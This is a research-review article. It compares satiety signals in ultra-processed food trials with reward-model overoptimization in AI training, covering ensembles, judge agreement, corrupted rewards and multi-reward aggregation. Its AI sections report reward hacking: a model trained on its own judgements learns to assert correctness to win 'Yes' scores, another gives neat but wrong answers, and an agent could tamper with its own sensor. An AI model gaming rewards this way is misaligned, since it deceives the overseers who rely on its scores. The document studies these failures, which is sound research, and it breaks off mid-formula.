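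The best evidence on eating speed comes from the RESTRUCTURE trial, reported in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 41 adults ate two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one with textures that slow eating and one with textures that speed it up. Each meal served was about three times a standard Dutch portion. The diets had the same energy density, about 1.5 kcal per gram, and participants liked them equally. Participants ate 2,301 kcal a day on the slow diet and 2,671 on the fast one. The difference lasted the full two weeks, but they did not report noticeably different appetite before or after meals.

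Fat also supplied 22 per cent of the energy served on the slow diet and 33 per cent on the fast one. Adjusting for this reduces the difference in intake from about 370 to 310 kcal a day, so fat probably does not explain most of it. Body fat fell by 0.43 kg on the slow diet, though body weight did not differ significantly between the diets. The participants were young and mostly of normal weight, and two weeks is too short to show whether a slow signal such as leptin would eventually restore their intake.

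### Hall's follow-up trial

Hall designed a second inpatient trial to separate the effects of energy density from those of "hyper-palatable" combinations of ingredients: fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. Participants ate each of four diets for a week. The slides for *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) contain an interim analysis of 18 people, half the planned number.

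| Diet | Energy density without drinks (kcal per gram) | Energy from hyper-palatable foods | Daily intake above the minimally processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 1.01 | 55% | About 170 kcal |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 1.90 | 56% | About 800 kcal |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyper-palatable | 1.95 | 74% | About 1,000 kcal |

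The last column combines the differences on the slides, which are about 170, 630 and 200 kcal between successive diets in the table. These add up to the total of 1,000 kcal. Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, instead describes 630 kcal as the difference between the low-density ultra-processed diet and the one with the most hyper-palatable food. That would leave 370 kcal between the low-density diet and the minimally processed one, but the slides show no such difference.

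On this reading, raising energy density had the largest effect. The diets did not differ significantly in eating speed, appetite ratings or pleasantness, so the effect does not seem to require faster eating. More hyper-palatable food added about 200 kcal, but this was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The comparison also favours energy density because it nearly doubled, while the share of hyper-palatable food rose by only 18 percentage points.

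Hall told Liebman that people did not overeat on the low-density ultra-processed diet, although it still contained many additives. The interim data are less clear, because people ate an extra 170 kcal on that diet. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.11), but with 18 people the trial could easily miss an effect of that size. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists the trial as complete in August 2025, with 66 people enrolled. In October 2025 Hall was still analysing the data, so these estimates could change.

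### Sensitivity to energy-rich meals

According to the passive overconsumption hypothesis, people eat a similar amount of food whatever its energy density, and so take in too much energy from dense food. Flynn and colleagues tested this in *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* (2022) by analysing the individual meals from Hall's 2019 trial. They found that above a threshold of energy density, people ate smaller meals as density rose, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the extra energy.

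A simple model could produce such a threshold. Suppose a person stops eating after either 500 grams or 750 kcal, whichever comes first. Below 1.5 kcal per gram, volume ends the meal, so energy intake rises with density. Above it, energy ends the meal, so the person eats 375 grams at 2 kcal per gram and 250 grams at 3. If the brain instead added the volume and energy signals, meal weight would fall more gradually and energy intake would keep rising. People are sensitive to energy in both models, but only in the first are they fully protected from overeating very dense food.

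People can be sensitive to a meal's energy density even if the gut does not detect the energy before they finish eating. They may take less of a food they know to be rich. People compensate poorly when energy density is changed secretly, which suggests that such expectations explain much of this sensitivity. Serving sizes may also matter, because the two diets offered the same energy and people on the denser diet were therefore served less food by weight.

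Flynn's result therefore counts against the claim that people eat a fixed weight of food, but not against the claim that energy-dense food increases intake. In the same trial, people still ate 508 kcal a day more on the diet with denser solid food. They may have eaten smaller portions of the richest meals, but not small enough to offset the extra energy density.

### Joint failure, one main cause, or reward

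These results are consistent with three explanations of overeating. Several weakened signals may together fail to stop a meal that any one of them could have ended at full strength. One property, such as energy density or eating speed, may cause most of the effect. Or the signals may work normally while the reward from the food outweighs them.

Energy density is the most likely main cause, since it accounted for about 630 of the 1,000 kcal in Hall's interim results. But it cannot be the only one, because intake still changed by 369 kcal a day in RESTRUCTURE, which held density constant. Neither trial shows that one property needs the other to affect intake. Each had a large effect while the other stayed about the same, which is more consistent with the brain adding satiety signals together than with a single intact signal being enough to end a meal.

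To test for joint failure, researchers would have to vary energy density and eating speed separately and together. Forde and colleagues cite a lunch experiment in which combinations of the two raised intake by 179 kcal or lowered it by 394 kcal compared with an average lunch. The combinations matter, but to detect joint failure, researchers would have to compare them with the effect of each property alone. Even without joint failure, the two effects should multiply. If faster eating raises the weight eaten by 18 per cent, and higher density raises the energy eaten by 30 per cent, together they would raise the energy eaten by 53 per cent (1.18 × 1.30 = 1.53). Only an increase well above 53 per cent would suggest that weakening one signal had made the loss of the other more harmful.

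Reward has less support as the main explanation. People rated the diets as equally pleasant in both of Hall's trials and in RESTRUCTURE. Forde and de Graaf describe a field study in which soldiers ate more of the foods they liked better, but only up to the middle of the rating scale. However, pleasantness ratings do not measure everything that makes people keep eating. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* distinguishes experienced palatability from palatability defined by ingredients. Hall's "hyper-palatable" foods are defined by ingredients, so they could raise intake without raising ratings.

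Ultra-processed food may not weaken every satiety signal. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* describes 21 adults who spent 54 hours on each of two ultra-processed diets. They had more PYY and less ghrelin on the high-protein diet than on the normal-protein diet, changes that should reduce appetite. They also ate 196 kcal a day less, but still took in 18 per cent more energy than they used, compared with 32 per cent on the normal-protein diet. Either the food's reward or its energy density and the speed of eating outweighed the stronger hormonal signals, but the trial cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no minimally processed diet. SciTechDaily's *Same Calories, Same Nutrients* reports that an ultra-processed meal also raised insulin more than a minimally processed meal with almost the same nutrients, though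 a rise after one meal is weak evidence about later eating.

A clearer test would measure stomach volume, gut hormones and fullness when people stop eating. If people on different diets stop at similar levels of these signals but after eating different amounts of energy, the signals are misleading. If they keep eating past the levels that normally end a meal, something is overriding the signals. A drug that reduces food reward should then shrink the difference in energy intake between diets, even if stomach stretch and hormones stay the same. The evidence so far best supports the explanation that energy-dense, quickly eaten food produces misleading signals, though reward may also contribute.

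### Selection by sales

If less filling foods sell better, food makers may in effect be optimizing against satiety signals, even if nobody designs the foods to be less filling. The result would be a proxy failure of the kind that John and colleagues describe.

But the same foods could become common for other reasons. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policies meant to prevent starvation encouraged the production of cheap calories. The United States now grows enough corn, soy, wheat and rice to supply about 15,000 kcal per person per day, and food makers use some of it as cheap ingredients. If companies dry food only to preserve it and this raises its energy density, the rise is an open failure, because selection for overeating didn't cause it. It becomes a closed failure if people eat more of the dry product and buy it again, and those sales lead companies to make the next version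 even denser.

Sales data could help distinguish these cases. Among similar products with the same price, advertising and shelf life, selection against satiety signals should favour softer, denser versions and make successive versions less filling per kilojoule. The trials of single diets cannot show this because they removed price, marketing and choice between brands.

RESTRUCTURE gives some evidence that such selection is weak or incomplete. Forde and colleagues bought the ingredients for both diets on the Dutch market, and they cost about 37 euros a day for the slow diet and 36 for the fast one. Products that slow eating had therefore survived on the market alongside products that speed it up, and participants liked both equally.

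## Combining several reward models in AI training, from 2023

Food makers may select for weak satiety signals without meaning to, but AI developers deliberately select a language model's answers for a high score on a proxy. The proxy is usually a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a combination of several reward models, called an ensemble, is harder to exploit than one.

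### Reward models and best-of-K selection

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a model that gives each answer a score r, such that:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two answers score equally, people should be equally likely to prefer either, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent of people should prefer it. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

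Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-K selection, a language model writes K answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write answers of the kind that score well. Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-K selection, it is approximately:

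KL = ln K − (K − 1)/K

This gives 0.19 for the best of two answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection raises the proxy score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

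The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimization. For best-of-K selection, the gold score followed a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score is 0.39 for the best of two answers, peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

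Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimize more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality always rises with the proxy score. Only a fraction of each gain is real:

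real share of a gain = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real, so selection is inefficient but never harmful. Actual quality can fall only if the errors are of a different kind. For example, a few bad answers might receive extremely high scores, and searching through more answers makes finding them more likely.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere and clarified the role of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization in methods that train the language model on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more optimization a larger set of comparisons can support. They analysed a simplified model in which the true qualities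 of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and D is the permitted KL divergence, then:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of D and ln(1 + 2pM))

If one answer in a hundred suits the prompt, the gain is at most 2.9σ with 3,000 comparisons and at most 4.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than half.

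Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, growth with ln M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth was slow. They used one proxy at a time, so their results don't show whether several would have done better.

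### Mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

- mean: the average score
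- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement. In this invented example, it is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Poor, and one model overrates it | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
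| Poor, and all five overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The other two rules reject the second answer. The worst-case rule in effect lets any one model block an answer, much as a meal would end if any one satiety signal were enough to stop it. None of the three rules rejects the third answer.

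Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers reversed a random quarter of the training labels in some experiments. With proxies of 44 million parameters and selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

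In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model was trained on the mean, but only about 20 per cent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The model trained on the mean had evidently learned to give answers that only some of the reward models overrated, and the uncertainty-weighted rule discouraged such answers by penalizing disagreement.

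The design favoured ensembles in one respect. The gold model was correct by definition, so its labels had no bias, only the random errors that the researchers added. Human raters can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and every reward model trained on their ratings may then acquire it.

Running five reward models also takes a lot of computing power. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single model with three scoring layers, which needs less and still reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning. But the three scores come from the same underlying network, so an error in that network could affect them all.

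### Different pretraining, shared exploits

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences to test whether the source of an ensemble's diversity matters. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it for a particular task. The researchers pretrained five versions of the T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

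The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. The answers that one model ranked highest also received lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models with the same pretraining. Pretraining had therefore left errors that fine-tuning with a new seed did not remove.

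Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the summaries each ensemble selected with those of the original language model. It rated the selected summaries higher 90 per cent of the time when the ensemble's five members had different pretraining, 87.3 per cent when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent when an average single reward model made the selection. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining also showed overoptimization least often.

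The choice of rule mattered less than Coste's results suggest. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule was generally inferior. A problem with reward models may contribute to such differences between studies. Preference data only compare answers to the same prompt, so a model could add 10 points to every answer to that prompt without changing its predictions. Another model's scores would then always be the lowest, and the first model would have no effect under the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training objective to keep scores near zero, which makes them comparable across models.

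Five exploits worked on every member of an ensemble. After training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error.

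In these cases, training moved the answers far from anything in the preference data. The reward models had learned weak associations from that data, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and all applied them in the same way to much longer summaries. Their agreement did not reveal the problem because the preference data contained no such answers.

The model used to check the results could share this weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, they detected more overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

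A later comparison by Fu and Xue (2026), *UMM-RM*, has the same limitation. They trained a reward model with eight internal sub-networks, called experts, then merged the experts into one network by averaging their parameters. In tests with a small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the merged reward model generally reached higher gold scores than mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles of four models, at least when training used one always-active expert plus four or more others for each piece of text. Its gold score still peaked and then fell. The gold model had learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it may also have missed errors that they shared.

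### What disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab, whose paper appeared in August 2026, explain mathematically why agreement between judges can mislead. A judge here is any model that scores answers, including a language model that grades them on request. Once the judges use a common scale, each score has three parts:

score = true quality + an offset for the prompt + an error for this answer

The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cannot change which one wins. The error can. In the simplest case it is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a part u that belongs to one judge. If there are J judges and these parts are independent, then:

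variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The second formula assumes that the judges' offsets are equal. Averaging the judges' scores, like averaging satiety signals, does not reduce the error they share, and disagreement does not measure that error.

If four reward models share no error and each has a separate error with variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.25 and their expected disagreement is 0.75. If four other models share an error with variance 0.81 and each has a separate error with variance 0.04, their expected disagreement is only 0.03, but their average has an error variance of 0.82. A developer who chose the group that disagreed less would get more than three times the error variance.

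More data from the same judges would not solve this. If every judge scores a long answer two points higher than a short one, the long answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and every judge may overrate length by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any error that all judges share and that varies between answers. Detecting such an error requires either an assumption about the errors or a measure of quality that does not come from the judges.

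### How search magnifies the remaining error

Selection makes errors larger than they are on average, because an answer is more likely to win if the judges overrate it. Afrin and Shihab set a limit on this effect. Let v be the variance of the judges' average error, and suppose that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K answers, and for any positive number t:

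expected largest error ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2

Choosing t = √(2 ln K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Leaving out the prompt's offset, this gives:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

Overstatement is the winner's combined score minus its true quality. The table gives the limit in standard deviations of one judge's error, for judges whose errors are independent and for judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

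| Judges | Best of 4 | Best of 32 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| One hundred, correlation 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of answers searched, rising by about 40 per cent from 32 answers to 1,024. Correlation between the judges matters more here, since the limit is higher for four correlated judges and 32 answers than for four independent judges and 1,024 answers. Increasing the number of correlated judges from four to a hundred lowers the limit by only about a tenth.

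Answers do not necessarily get worse as overstatement grows. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and both quality and error are independent and normally distributed. By Gao's formula, the share of a gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is 50 per cent with one judge, 62 per cent with four correlated judges and 80 per cent with four independent ones. The selected answer still gets better as K grows. Afrin and Shihab also show that the expected loss relative to the best available answer is at most twice the limit on overstatement, but this does not guarantee that more search improves quality.

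The results assume that the judges' scores are on a common scale and that the answers come from a distribution specified in advance. Over that distribution, the errors must average zero after the prompt's offset is removed. Very large errors must also be rare, because even an accurate estimate of v gives little information about a few answers with enormous errors. The results extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors meet the same conditions at each step. Reinforcement learning can violate this requirement by moving towards answers that the judges score inaccurately, as in Eisenstein's experiments.

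### Finding an outside anchor

If a researcher measures the judges' errors against one noisy anchor, the anchor's own errors look like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the judges with two anchors. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, multiplying the two sets of measured errors and averaging the products cancels the anchors' noise.

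In a simulation where the true value of v was 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623. Suitable anchors were harder to find among real reward models. Two models from different families agreed only moderately on answers to school mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts their correlation was −0.21, meaning that answers one rated highly tended to score lower on the other, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

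Mathematics problems with known answers provide a better test. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score from five judges was correct 10 per cent of the time. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so this method missed most of the available improvement. Five judges still did better than one, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the reduction in overstatement was clearer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than the average.

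In a separate test, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, by the effective-number formula for correlated signals. That estimate used another reward model as the anchor, so some of the apparent shared error may have been the anchor's. Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error in the GSM8K test, but with only 80 problems for calibration, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

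### Four judges during training

In these experiments, Afrin and Shihab mostly selected from answers that a fixed language model had already written. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts instead used rewards from judges to train the language model itself. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems. After each solution, a judge that had not seen the true answer was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

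When the model was trained on its own judgements of its solutions, its accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, close to the result of training on the true answers. When the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answer or asserted that it had to be correct. The model had learned to write text that made "Yes" more likely, whether or not the solution was right.

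Rentschler and Roberts then used four different models as judges: the model in training and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their four log-probabilities. It was smoother than the reward from one judge, but GSM8K accuracy again rose and later collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The researchers plot the fall but do not give its size in numbers. They report that the model again found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly even though the solutions were wrong.

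This result is more informative because the reward averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which penalizes a single firm rejection heavily. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.23, lower than the −0.69 that results if all four give it 0.5. An answer that exploited three judges but was firmly rejected by the fourth would therefore have received a low reward. To keep raising the reward, the model had to find text that also worked at least partly on the most resistant judge.

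The four judges were not fully independent, however, because one of them was the model in training, so its judgements changed along with its answers. In an earlier test with SmolLM3 as the only judge, accuracy had also begun to fall after a peak. Rentschler and Roberts did not test a worst-case rule or a penalty for disagreement, and their training objective did not include the KL penalty that Coste and colleagues had needed to prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that four models from different developers can share an error that training can find, but not that every ensemble would fail this way. The researchers could see the collapse because GSM8K has known answers, which they also used to anchor the reward in a further test.

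## Combining rewards of different kinds in AI training

All four judges in the experiment estimated whether a solution was correct. Developers can also combine rewards that measure different things, much as the stomach senses volume and the intestine senses nutrients. For example, a program might earn one reward for passing its tests and another for running quickly. A program that exploits one reward may score badly on the other, but the developer has to decide how much to weight each reward.

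### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed what a learning agent can do when some of its rewards are wrong. The agent moves between states, or situations, each with a true reward and an observed reward. A state is corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives a misleading reading of the highest possible reward.

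In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. For example, a robot cannot use anything it observes in the kitchen to check the reward reading it gets in the shower.

No agent can reliably do well without some limit on the corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The corruption also differs between the two worlds, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and its true reward, averaged over the two, is always one half. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round.

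Knowing that only a few states are corrupt is not enough for an agent to identify the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward only from that state. Reports from other states help. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An agent observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent also receives a report in each state about the other, and the reports from both states agree that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for this to be wrong, so it must be right.

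If at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, since most of those observations must then be correct. If three states may be corrupt, observations from seven different states are enough. In practice, these observations might come from stories that describe other situations, or from a person's careful evaluation in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect agents that use several sources to be the safest. They note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

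The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. For example, a short circuit in the shower does not affect reports received in the kitchen. But a person who overrates long answers will do so wherever the agent is, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that misjudgements of this kind need different assumptions. Satiety signals have the same weakness, since sucralose activates sensors in both the mouth and the gut in mice.

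### Rewards that count up to a threshold

Even an accurate reward may stop tracking quality once training has pushed it far enough. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to find that point for each of two rewards and stop there. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched the real reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged quality by averaging several automatic measures that were not part of the reward.

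When they trained the model on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's level at this peak its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate proxy points, and using that pair gave better results.

Ordinary training maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues instead kept the model as close as possible to its original version while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point:

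objective = closeness to the original model + sum of [weight × (reward − threshold)]

During training, a reward's weight rises while the reward is below its threshold and falls once it is above. In one version the weight cannot drop below zero, so a reward that has reached its threshold stops influencing training. In the other it can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down. Both versions produced better quality than the fixed sum. The second did slightly better, perhaps because the intent score in the first kept rising past its proxy point. The second version also maintained quality better than the fixed sum when training lasted three times as long.

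Satiation is similar, since liking for a food fades during a meal. A negative weight is more like the discomfort of overeating. In both cases the threshold must be set correctly. A stomach that signals fullness at a fixed volume sets the threshold too high for energy-dense food. Moskovitz and colleagues found that setting thresholds 10 per cent too high or too low reduced quality.

They also needed the quality measure to find the thresholds, which they list as a weakness. Their experiment used only two rewards and a small model, and the quality measure was itself a proxy for human judgement.

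Everitt and colleagues suggest a different use of a threshold, called quantilisation. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above the threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. Suppose there are 1,000 states with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one state is corrupt. A threshold of about 0.97 leaves some 32 states, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is about 3 per cent, and the average true reward is at least 0.94. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward might get no true reward. This protection depends on corrupt states being rare among those with high observed rewards.

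A gentler approach keeps every reward active but makes each further gain count for less. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that a simple sum can hide a very low score. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on three qualities and 0.1 on a fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. Both total 2.8. If the developer adds the logarithms of the scores instead, the totals are −2.6 and −1.4, so the balanced answer ranks higher. This matters most when the low score concerns something critical, such as safety.

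### Homeostatic objectives

A homeostatic objective goes further by penalizing excess as well as shortage, as the body does with its temperature. If an agent needs 10 units each of food and water, a simple version is:

penalty = (food − 10)² + (water − 10)²

With 9 units of food and 4 of water, the penalty is 1 + 36 = 37. Another unit of food reduces it by 1, while another unit of water reduces it by 11, so the agent should look for water. Once it has 10 units of both, more of either increases the penalty.

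*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a post that builds on its author's proposals from 2017 and 2018, recommends giving AI systems multiple homeostatic goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes balancing several objectives as a basic ability of animals that is difficult for AI systems. One reason it gives is that developers usually express a system's goal as a single function to maximize.

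In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) start from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A soft maximin rule gives the most weight to the objective that is doing worst but still takes account of the others, whereas a strict maximin rule considers only the worst.

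To test such ideas, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) developed benchmarks with several objectives and several agents in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. They argue that existing safety tests neglect principles from biology and economics. Such benchmarks can show whether an agent balances the quantities it is given as goals, but not whether those quantities are good measures of what people want.

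Critics can object that an agent with a limited goal may still put unlimited effort into it. An agent with a full water tank might build a wall to protect it, then a second wall in case the first fails. If each wall halves the remaining risk of losing the water, the agent always gains something by building another. The usual reply is that protective measures have diminishing returns too, so the agent should soon find a better use for its resources. But this works only if something else in the objective counts against building the extra wall, and an agent that has met all its other needs may have no reason to stop.

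A homeostatic agent also regulates a measurement, which can be wrong. For example, a lack of leptin makes the brain treat large fat stores as a shortage. If an AI system has access to its own sensor, changing the reading might even be easier than restoring the quantity that the sensor measures.

### How a sum can favour the easy reward

Combining rewards can also misdirect training even when each reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. If the rewards have equal weights and neither answer meets the length target, a correct answer in the wrong format earns as much as a wrong answer in the right format. Training uses only the total, so it cannot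 distinguish the two.

Models learn format and length more easily than mathematics. In one run that rewarded all three, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between training steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2, as the model learned to write short, neatly formatted but wrong answers.

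Recovery is hard because of the way the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, accuracy does not distinguish them, so the comparison depends only on format and length. This happens in more groups as correct answers become rarer.

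Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights during training. Their method gives more weight to rewards that are lagging, fluctuating or no longer improving. The table shows average scores, out of 100, on three sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
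| Equal, fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights reduced the model's accuracy by a third, yet gave it the highest average score in the table. That average weights the three scores equally, as the faulty reward did, so it can be high even when accuracy falls. The changing weights improved accuracy but somewhat lowered the format and length scores. In a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, equal weights instead raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and changing weights raised it to 18.6.

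A month later, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explained mathematically why an easy reward can take over. In their model, a system can make a serious attempt at a task or take a shortcut. The shortcut always earns the easy reward, and with probability η it earns the main reward as well. A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns only the main reward, with probability ρ, or nothing. If the developer adds the two rewards, the difference in average payoff is:

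shortcut − serious attempt = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)

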